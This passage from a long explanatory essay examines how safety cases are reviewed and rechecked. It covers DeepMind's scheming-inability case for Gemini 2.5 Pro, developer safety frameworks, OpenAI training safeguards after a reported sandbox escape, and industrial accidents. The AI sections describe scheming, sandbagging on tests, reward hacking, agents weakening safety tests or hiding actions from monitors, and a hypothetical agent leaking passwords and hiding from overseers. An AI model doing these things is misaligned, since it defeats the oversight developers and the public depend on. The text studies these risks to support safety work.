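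The company can use these figures to set a grace period in advance. A month would be reasonable for the tank, because the rate stays within the limit until then. After that, the depot should treat the assumption that the channels work as unsupported and take a hedging action, such as lowering the maximum fill level or having someone watch every delivery. If it can do neither, it should stop filling the tank until staff have tested the channels.

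Someone who is not under pressure to keep the depot running should decide on any extension, and each extension should have an end date. Otherwise exceptions can become routine, as they did when Mulloy waived the launch constraint on the space shuttle six times in a row.

When staff do the overdue test, they should record the device's condition before they clean or adjust it. If a technician frees a sticking valve and then writes "passed", the engineers will think the longer interval did no harm. The company should also find out why the test was late. If late tests are common, the maintenance team probably can't keep to the schedule, and every failure probability engineers calculated from that schedule is too low.

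## What do AI developers' safety cases assume, and how are the assumptions rechecked?

Some AI developers' safety cases assume that a model cannot do certain things. Unlike a fuel depot operator, who has no interest in making valves wear out faster, these developers are working hard to make their models more capable. Their progress can therefore make a reassuring test result out of date.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

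In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It dealt with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Showing that a model has no such goals is very hard, so DeepMind argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the skill to cause severe harm by scheming while the company used it internally.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the outside review from April 2026, describes an argument with two steps:

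- A scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

A stealthy model can act against its overseers' wishes without getting caught. A model with situational awareness can identify and exploit facts about itself and its circumstances, such as how the company is using it.

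To support the first step, DeepMind considered how a model might sabotage code, sabotage research or steer the company into bad decisions. It then compared the model with an employee, reasoning that oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. To support the second step, DeepMind gave the model five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness, and concluded from the results that the model was not capable enough.

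The negation test picks out at least six load-bearing premises.

| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| Under ordinary oversight, only exceptionally stealthy people can cause severe harm | One approved change does enormous damage |
| DeepMind oversees AI agents at least as closely as it oversees employees | Agents write more code than anyone can review |
| The tests call for the same abilities as real scheming | The model fails a test for some unrelated reason |
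| The model did its best on the tests | It underperformed on purpose, or the testers did not bring out its full ability |
| The system in use is no more capable than the model in the tests | Employees give it extra tools, memory or information |
| The model's immediate successors will not be much more capable | New training improves the relevant abilities |

The stealth tests and the situational awareness tests in DeepMind's safety case can fail for the same reasons. If only the stealth tests were misleading, the argument would still hold as long as the model lacked situational awareness. But a model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could do so on both sets of tests, and testers who use the model badly would get low scores on both. DeepMind listed these problems as doubts about each set, but it did not show how likely they were to affect both at once.

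Sandbagging is a particular problem here because it requires a model to have some awareness that it is being tested. A model with that awareness could also sandbag DeepMind's tests for it, so the tests are most trustworthy when the model lacks the ability they are meant to detect.

### The outside review

Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of the authors, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create.

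The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't adopt one another's views. They then drew a model of the system that DeepMind's employees might be using, worked out how it could lead to severe harm, searched every step of the argument for defeaters and wrote three countercases. Many of the problems in the final review were already on their lists after the first reading, and the reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work had spotted more of them. A developer that can't wait three months could probably still learn a lot by asking several experienced outsiders to read its case separately.

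The premise about ordinary oversight was the easiest to attack. DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. They responded with two accidents in which people under ordinary oversight did great damage without any stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and by one estimate cost Britain alone up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

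CrowdStrike is the stronger of the two examples. DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike failure passes that threshold, but Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. Both failures were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly worried about deliberate sabotage, which a saboteur has to hide. Even so, a saboteur could submit a change that looks like an honest mistake and do the damage before anyone investigates. DeepMind's diagram of its argument also claimed that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", which one large accident is enough to disprove.

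It is also doubtful that a model would need both abilities. DeepMind cited a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues as expert consensus that a harmful model would need situational awareness. According to the reviewers, Cotra's report supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but doesn't specify how much. Ngo and colleagues also discuss failures that don't require situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on its task.

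People may also give a model access it would otherwise lack. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a safety researcher tests an AI agent in an isolated environment but mistakenly gives it a privileged account and open internet access. The agent finds passwords and confidential code, sends some of the passwords outside the company and sets itself up where its overseers can't reach it. To do this, it would need to be good at hacking and long-term planning. Stealth and situational awareness would help but wouldn't be essential.

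### What DeepMind's tests measured

Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness pose much the same problem, in which the model can finish its task only if it notices that it must change a configuration file. In the other two, it has to repair a broken tool or find information in a log. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. The nine similar tests give good evidence about that situation but much less about others.

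A model that understood its situation could also fail these tests because it gave up too soon or used the tools badly. Each test is a single session, so the tests would not detect a model that gradually learned about its surroundings from stored notes and repeated use.

Two of the five stealth tests were more informative. In one, the model had to find an opportunity to subvert its task, act on it and remove the traces. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an automatic monitor would miss it. Poor results on these tests are what one would expect from a model with little ability to act stealthily. But the reviewers counted two other tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. One of these tested whether models could sabotage decisions, and current models swayed people 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. That may show persuasiveness more than stealth, though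 a model that can persuade its overseers has less need to hide from them.

Overall, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use. Bloomfield and Rushby described this gap between something measured and something useful for evidence in general.

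Part of the gap arises because DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself. The reviewers' diagram of a realistic system has 11 components, one of which is the language model. Others hold its memory, give it tools, set its permissions, monitor its actions and bring in human reviewers. Memory and tools could let the system do things the model cannot do alone, such as combining many harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. Monitors and strict permissions could make it safer. Nobody can tell how dangerous a system is from the model's score without knowing which of these components the system has.

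The reviewers could not tell who would be using the model, either. DeepMind wrote that its case covered "internal deployment", which might mean within DeepMind or across all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. An assumption about the deployment setting is hard to recheck if the case doesn't say what that setting includes.

### Oversight that weakens with use

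The assumption that DeepMind oversees its AI agents as closely as it oversees its employees could be true at first but become false. In the reviewers' example, a company first gives an agent small jobs, such as writing tests for code. As the agent does well, employees give it harder work and check it less. Eventually it writes most of the new software, and few people understand the result well enough to notice a problem. This could happen even if the model has no harmful goals. The reviewers think it is highly plausible unless a company takes strong measures against it, because similar drift is well documented in industries with far more safety experience.

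The reviewers also worry that AI models may help build the tools later used to check AI models. For example, an agent might slightly loosen the pass mark in a safety test or leave a gap in the code that logs its actions. This would cause no immediate harm, but months later a more capable successor could pass the weakened test or use the gap. The reviewers rate the likelihood of this as low to moderate but rising. Such sabotage would undermine retesting, because each new result would depend on the assumption that earlier models had not tampered with the testing software. Someone would need to check that software using tools and people the models could not influence.

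### How far to trust the review

The reviewers praised DeepMind's clearly structured argument, its thoughtful tests and its decision to publish them for others to use. They also found DeepMind unusually open about its own weaknesses. It had already named about half of the defeaters the reviewers listed. Its main failure was that it neither resolved those doubts nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

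Their own work had limits too. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the reviewers started and could comment on a draft near the end, but they had little other contact with the company. They did not know whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may have been stricter than DeepMind intended. Some of their complaints, such as the one about missing side-warrants, concern the rules of a method that Bloomfield helped to design. Their countercases show only that DeepMind had not established that the model couldn't cause severe harm.

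The reviewers of the DeepMind case say METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has done the most closely related work. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers say their work differs from METR's partly because they had so little contact with DeepMind.

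### The York critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at the University of York, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that published proposals for AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing badly wrong with it. In aerospace, they write, engineers justify a design by the decisions they made throughout its development. Tests, such as throwing birds into engines, are only part of the argument.

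They want developers to start a safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. They drew an example argument about two hazards. One is that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. For each hazard, they ask what the developer did during development, at release and afterwards.

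In the weapons example, the risk begins with training data that contains dangerous information. Developers can't remove all of it, so they train the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is imperfect, so they add further safeguards. Someone with the authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A record like this would help with rechecking because it gives the reason for each safeguard. If developers found a better way to filter the data, or people found a way round the refusals, the developers could see which later steps to reconsider.

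The criticism fits DeepMind's case well, since it relies almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, whose sketch required a new safety case once a system improved beyond the margin the existing case allowed. Feakins and colleagues accept that Buhl's team briefly discussed the system's whole life cycle.

The comparison with aircraft also has limits. An engineer choosing the shape of a fan blade can calculate most of what it will do, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. The York researchers themselves expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for such systems. A good record of development decisions would still be useful, but developers would also need to test the finished model.

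### What developers have committed to

Most AI developers have published less detailed arguments than DeepMind's, but 12 of them have published frameworks that describe how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent.

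Several of the weaknesses bear directly on assumptions. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. If a company assumes that its safeguards keep the risk "acceptable", almost no test result can prove it wrong. Most companies also scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, although unstated assumptions are likely to concern those risks. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, so an outsider could not predict what the company would do if a check failed.

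Such vagueness may soon have legal consequences. A Californian law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines could encourage companies to keep their commitments, but also to commit to less. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already weakened over time without a clear justification.

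The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with good practices but a vague document would score badly. They also involve judgement, and the assessors work for SaferAI, whose researchers helped develop the criteria. One of them, Henry Papadatos, contributed to the review of DeepMind's safety case, so the two assessments are not entirely independent. But the criteria do not seem impossibly strict, since a company that matched the highest score achieved on each criterion would get 54 per cent, three times the median.

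### When an AI test result expires

DeepMind does allow for progress between tests. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could become dangerous enough to need extra precautions, and sets a lower alert threshold for each one. According to the reviewers, DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. The reviewers cite its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model and its tests.

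The reviewers object that DeepMind is working to improve many of the abilities that could make this assumption false. A useful assistant has to plan, solve problems creatively and work out what other people know and believe, and a scheming model could use the same abilities to deceive its overseers. DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but it did not tie this period to anything it could measure. The reviewers want developers to say what behaviour would show that a safety case had expired.

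An alert threshold is a reasonable answer to this objection if the gap below the critical level is large enough. Suppose a developer can measure a dangerous capability on a scale where it doubles at a steady rate. The time left is:

time left = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ current level)

A model at a quarter of the limit reaches it after two doublings. That takes eight months if the capability doubles every four months, but about six months if it doubles every 89 days.

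| Current level | Time left if capability doubles every four months | Time left if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the limit | 12 months | About 9 months |
| One-quarter of the limit | 8 months | About 6 months |
| Half of the limit | 4 months | About 3 months |

The developer also needs time to respond. If building and checking new safeguards takes two months, the basic rule for retesting allows a little under six months between tests at the slower rate and a little under four at the faster one. Testing every four months would therefore be safe at the slower rate but slightly too infrequent at the faster one, even though the model's score is the same in both cases.

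Test scores can also be too low. If testers bring out only half of a model's true ability, a model that seems to be at a quarter of the limit is really at half. At the slower rate, it would reach the limit in four months instead of eight. A developer that suspects this could set a lower alert threshold or test more often.

The calculation is hardest to apply to the abilities in DeepMind's safety case. Nobody has a good scale for stealth, and it isn't clear what "half as stealthy as the best humans" would mean. Progress may also be uneven, since a new tool or a longer memory can improve a system suddenly. If so, four months, or whatever period is chosen, should be the longest a result stays valid, and some changes should require a retest sooner.

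A model that becomes good enough at hiding its abilities can also hide them from the stealth tests. Repeating the tests would then produce further reassuring results but no new information. The reviewers point out that DeepMind did not explain how it would notice when this had happened.

### What triggers a new test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies, found that developers typically planned tests during training, before release and after release. The developers differed in what would trigger the next test.

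*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's original policy, describes a plan to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute usually means the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defended such a short interval by pointing out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less, so Anthropic's approach at the time might have missed it. A developer that tested at every doubling would test at least once during any threefold increase and at least twice during any fivefold one. But testing only when compute doubles would miss improvements that need no extra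 training, such as giving the model a new tool.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability levels at which the company must add safeguards. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical level while still in development, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the risks of models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

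OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation. Employees then use it for practical work before the company releases it to others. Each move is a sensible time to recheck assumptions because it changes what the model can reach, much as moving guidance software from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5 exposed it to a different flight path.

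| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A date | DeepMind's regular round of tests | Unusually fast progress between tests |
| More training | OpenAI's original plan to test at every doubling of compute | New tools or memory added after training |
| A capability level | OpenAI's High and Critical levels | An ability that the tests do not reveal |
| A new stage of use | OpenAI's review before employees use a model | Gradual changes within a stage |

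No single trigger covers all of these gaps, so developers need several, including some for changes outside the model. For example, if employees start approving an agent's code without reading it, DeepMind's assumption about oversight fails even though the model and its scores haven't changed.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed why developers could not rely on sandboxing (running models in isolated environments) alone. A model that can break out of its sandbox may be dangerous while it is still in training, but developers had usually thought of safety cases as something to prepare before release.

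OpenAI's early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, propose requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use.

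Many of the proposals would test or protect a particular assumption.

| Assumption | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|
| Training does not teach the model to cheat | Clean the training data and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment |
| The model behaves the same when it does not think it is being tested | Track how often it recognises a test, and set a level that blocks further progress |
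| The model's written reasoning shows what it is doing | Do not let the automatic graders see that reasoning |
| The model cannot leave its environment | Have versions of the model from the training run try to break out |
| Records show what the agents did | Store them where nobody can alter them |

The third proposal, which keeps a model's reasoning hidden from the graders (the software that awards rewards), is a shaping action. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. If the graders could also see the reasoning, the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good without revealing its plans.

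The guidelines also specify who must act, which many safety frameworks don't. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI wants several senior people, such as a head of research, a head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The executives in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

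The automatic pause is the strongest of these rules because it works even if nobody is paying attention or everyone is reluctant to stop. A veto helps only if someone is willing to use it, as Mulloy's waivers of his own launch constraint showed. Giving several people a veto is better than giving it to one, but if they all work for the same company and face the same deadline, they may all make the same mistake.

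### The September escape and its aftermath

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training used a network configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This was further evidence that OpenAI's models might not stay contained. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws, and it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

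In its November account, OpenAI wrote that it now runs this training without live internet access. It limits what a model may do inside its sandbox, uses virtual machines to separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. It also monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including whenever employees use them with tools. If one safeguard fails, another may prevent the harm or raise an alarm.

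The layers will fail together less often than identical backups would, but they could still share a weakness. For instance, one stolen administrator password might let an agent change both the network settings and the monitor. OpenAI continues to have teams of its strongest models attack the defences, which should find some of these weaknesses. A failed attack is good evidence that those models could not escape when they were tested, but weaker evidence about the next, more capable model, so the test has to be repeated as models improve. The company also has to assume that the attacking models are really trying and report everything they find.

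OpenAI has shortened its response time as well. IT之家 reports that a new control room can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order. That figure excludes the time it takes for the monitor to detect the problem and for a person, if needed, to decide that it is serious.

Outsiders have tested some of the monitoring. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reported that one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The reviewers of DeepMind's case, working mainly from published documents, had found gaps in an argument, whereas METR and Redwood found specific ways the safeguards could fail. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected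 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Until someone repeats the attacks on the repaired system, OpenAI is assuming that they no longer work.

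## Does listing and testing assumptions prevent accidents?

Outside reviews, repeated tests and pauses in training are expensive and take time that engineers could spend on other safety work. People who recommend listing and testing assumptions claim that it finds assumptions that would otherwise be missed, that organisations act on what it finds, and that they then have fewer accidents. There is some evidence for the first claim, mixed evidence for the second and hardly any for the third.

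### Finding assumptions

Several searches have found things that the people in charge had missed. RAND's team found eight unstated assumptions that the Army's doctrine relied on. A trial at a water-treatment plant found 37 warning signs that staff were not using. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found about as many new doubts as DeepMind had already listed.

None of these exercises had a comparison group. Experienced outsiders who simply read the same documents for as long might have found just as much. To separate the effect of the method from that of extra attention, researchers would have to give two similar teams the same design and the same time, and teach the method to only one.

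Leveson wrote down the assumptions behind TCAS without unreasonable effort, but she calls the experience anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluations.

A search for assumptions can also find little of use. Dewar and colleagues applied their method to an early list of equipment the Army wanted to modernise, which planners had ranked without regard to cost. The list covered almost anything that could happen, and the assumptions behind it were too general to be useful. The method worked only on plans in which people had already made difficult choices. Reviewers would probably have the same problem with a safety case that promises every imaginable safeguard.

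Dewar and colleagues conceded in 1993 that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works. Following one plan for years would not prove it either, unless a competing plan ran alongside. They proposed the more modest test of whether planners found the method useful, and called the method a success because the Army's doctrine and personnel planners had used it and other parts of the Army were considering it. American intelligence analysts have adopted a similar exercise, the key assumptions check, in which they list the beliefs behind a judgement and ask what could make each one false.

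Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* that engineers are often positive about safety cases, but this is weak evidence that safety cases help. The engineers could be right, but in the worst case, writing a safety case only gives them the impression that it was valuable.

### Acting on what the search finds

British hospitals provide the most detailed evidence on what happens next. Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) examined the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the steps a hospital follows to treat a patient. Nine hospitals took part between 2011 and 2016. According to THIS Institute's summary of the study, *What can safety cases offer for patient safety*, the researchers analysed 13 safety cases and conducted 143 interviews with project teams and senior leaders.

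The people involved thought the approach had potential, but finding a hazard often did not lead to fixing it. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety* reports that front-line staff could not fix all the problems they found, and some hazards seemed to be beyond the control of even the hospital's board. Senior leaders also had to choose between spending money on a risk that a safety case predicted and spending it on a problem that had already hurt patients. Choosing the second was not necessarily careless, since the hospital could not afford to fix everything.

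Some kinds of problem are also harder to fix than others. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* looked at hospitals where teams rehearse emergencies where they actually work, which reveals hidden hazards. In 15 interviews, staff described what happened to those hazards afterwards. One nurse said that colleagues had quickly dealt with a shortage of lead aprons and confusing oxygen connectors because there were easy solutions, but that processes were harder to change. This is discouraging, because many load-bearing assumptions concern how people work.

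Leveson makes the same complaint about companies in general, writing that many are slow to respond even when the signs of growing risk are clear. Union Carbide had its audit of Bhopal for two years before the accident. The water-treatment plant's managers did better by adopting some of the warning signs, but they may still fail to respond to them.

### Counting accidents

Habli and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, are broadly sympathetic to safety cases but call the evidence for their value "poor". The main study they found, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own work. Habli and colleagues consider reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully, such as the Channel Tunnel, to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

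One obstacle to measuring whether safety cases prevent serious accidents is that such accidents are rare. Suppose safety cases halve the number of accidents, and researchers compare 500 plants that use them with 500 that don't. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would have to wait for about 45 accidents in the group without safety cases.

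| Accidents at a plant without a safety case | Length of the study |
|---|---|
| One every 100 years | 9 years |
| One every 1,000 years | 90 years |
| One every 10,000 years | 900 years |

Even this assumes that the two groups are alike in every other way. In practice, no company wants to pay for two complete safety programmes on the same design, and few companies publish their safety cases or share their data.

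Habli and colleagues also suggest looking for earlier effects. They outline a study that would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents engineers produce under DO-178C, a standard for such software. Researchers would survey, interview and observe engineers to find out whether they had come to understand better how the software could contribute to an accident, then review safety reports from five years of operation. Habli and colleagues hypothesize that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for familiar software, such as the program that controls an airliner's wheel brakes, but prevents some incidents with software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. They admit that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it.

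Almost every other safety method also lacks evidence that it prevents accidents, so this is not a reason to prefer one of them to safety cases. Habli and colleagues think it is more useful to ask whether, and under what conditions, safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed rules for each industry.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016) examines 12 proposed methods for calculating how confident people should be in a safety case. It says that the inventors of such methods usually present an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. The NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, changed the inventors' own examples, and Rushby (2017) reports that all 12 methods could produce implausible answers. He thinks this is because they treat a safety case as a collection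 of evidence and ignore the logic that connects it. If he is right, such a method could give a high confidence score to an argument whose one load-bearing assumption has no support.

### Confirmation bias

People tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe, and someone who has to argue that a system is safe has a particular reason to do so. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why the system is safe, so its writers know their conclusion before they start. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias first among the problems Leveson identifies. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says research has shown that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

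Leveson has also suggested that the bias spreads to regulators, who may adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging it. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if so, civil aviation did not suffer badly from the same problem. Civil aviation's regulator authorises industry engineers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. A contributor to another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached it.

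These replies suggest that safety cases are no worse than other methods, but the bias could still do harm. The 737 MAX makes civil aviation an awkward example, because Boeing and the FAA both accepted an untested belief about pilots. Habli and colleagues also take the objection seriously, although they reject some other criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of a project.

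A better response is to require the company to look for defeaters and answer each one, so that its engineers get credit for finding reasons to doubt their own argument. Independent reviewers, or a second team paid to argue that the system is unsafe, have no conclusion of their own to protect, but they need enough time, expertise and freedom to object. If the company chooses and pays them, and can drop them after a critical report, they may end up with much the same bias as its own engineers.

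### Nimrod XV230

The best-known failure of a safety case involved Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, probably because escaping fuel touched a very hot pipe. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review of the accident, reported in 2009 that the people writing it had believed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. They therefore saw their job as documenting what everyone knew. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes his conclusion that the safety case was "riddled with errors", "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and had missed the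 key dangers.

The belief that the aircraft was safe was itself the load-bearing assumption, and it affected how people looked for all the others. An engineer who thinks a fire is practically impossible will not spend long tracing where leaking fuel could go. Independent review did not help either, and Haddon-Cave also criticised the work of QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to provide it.

Critics cite the Nimrod accident as proof that safety cases can do harm. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and said they had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. This could happen because a long safety case can persuade managers that someone has dealt with a danger.

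But the design had been dangerous for decades before anyone wrote the safety case, and the hot pipe would still have been there without one. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He wanted to keep safety cases, but in a shorter form that the people operating the aircraft could understand and use. He suggested calling them "risk cases" as a reminder that they "are about managing risk, not assuming safety".

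The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* warns of similar dangers in hospitals, where a safety case could become a paper exercise, stop reflecting everyday practice or be written by the wrong people. A contributor to the 2014 discussion described a better experience in *The Next Accident Awaits*. On a three-year railway project with 50 people, the safety case helped the team track which hazards it had dealt with as people joined and left. The engineer had evidence of a corrective action for each hazard, which is a reasonable test of whether a safety case is more than paperwork.

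### The shuttle's 600 measurements

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, letting hot gas in during re-entry. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to accept it.

The shuttle programme collected 600 measurements each month, but none of them showed that it was becoming more dangerous. Leveson believes organisations often collect a lot of data in the hope that some of it will be useful.

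More measurements can make a warning harder to see. If each of 600 measurements has a 1 per cent chance of falsely looking abnormal in a given month, staff will get about six false alarms a month. They will soon learn to explain these away, and may do the same with a real warning.

Companies can also measure the wrong thing. After incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland, investigators suggested that concentrating on injuries to individual workers might give companies a false sense of security. A refinery can have very few falls and cut fingers and still be close to an explosion. Companies have spent decades looking for warning signs that would work across a whole industry, such as a maintenance backlog, but Leveson sees little progress.

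Her remedy is to tie each measurement to a particular assumption. For *Columbia*, the assumption might have been "foam that comes off cannot seriously damage the wing", and the test would have been to fire foam at a wing panel. Investigators ran this test after the accident, and the foam broke a hole in the panel.

### The assumption nobody listed

Any list of assumptions is incomplete, and the assumption that causes the next accident may not be on it. A long, well-kept register could add to the danger if people think it is complete.

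For this reason, engineers also need protection that doesn't depend on the list. A carbon monoxide alarm wakes the household whether the cause is a taped-over vent, a bird's nest in the flue or something nobody has thought of. The engineers who chose the alarm only needed to know that the gas might build up. As Leveson points out, people can often protect against a hazard without knowing all its causes, although the protection may be less efficient than a measure aimed at one cause.

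She applies the same idea to Fukushima. She writes that it was reasonable to build a sea wall against the floods that seemed likely, but that the designers could also have assumed water would get over the wall one day and arranged the plant to keep some power when it did. They could have done this without correctly estimating the highest tsunami.

A safety margin also helps against errors that nobody has identified, as long as they are not too large. If a tank can tolerate five times the expected number of overfill demands, it can tolerate a doubling, whether the cause is an overlooked customer or a faulty gauge. But a margin can't help when an unlisted assumption fails in a way that bypasses it, as when staff fill the tank through a hose.

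Hedging actions rest on assumptions too. An alarm needs a working battery, and a spill wall round a fuel tank will hold the liquid but not the vapour, which could drift away and catch fire. But these assumptions are few and easy to test. A company that can't afford both a longer search for assumptions and a good hedge should often choose the hedge, especially for a new technology whose ways of failing are still unfamiliar.

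### The disagreement over AI

AI safety researchers disagree about how much of their effort should go into safety cases. Buhl and colleagues, who are in favour, accept that there is little evidence that safety cases work, but note that practitioners mostly consider them effective. They value safety cases for bringing different kinds of evidence together and exposing gaps in the reasoning. They also think safety cases suit a fast-changing technology better than fixed rules do, because the developer, who knows the system best, has to work out how to make it safe. They concede that rules are cheaper to follow, easier to enforce and more transparent.

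Joshua Clymer, who has written about how to justify the safety of advanced AI, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. While trying to write a safety case, he found a problem that ordinary tests would probably miss. An AI model might turn hostile too rarely for testers to see it but often enough for it to happen in use, and then persuade its other copies to do the same. He concluded that developers should use a variety of models that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, which would reduce the risk of common-cause failure.

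Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expects the opposite, that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will reason worse about whether it is. Leveson raises the same objection. Greenblatt also doubts that the effort would change what companies do. If very powerful AI arrives within about four years, he expects that developers will be unable to make a strong safety case because their security and their protection against scheming will be inadequate. He thinks the lack of a strong safety case is unlikely to make a company slow down on its own. His colleague Buck Shlegeris argues more generally that the field pays too much attention to futures in which people are willing to accept burdensome precautions.

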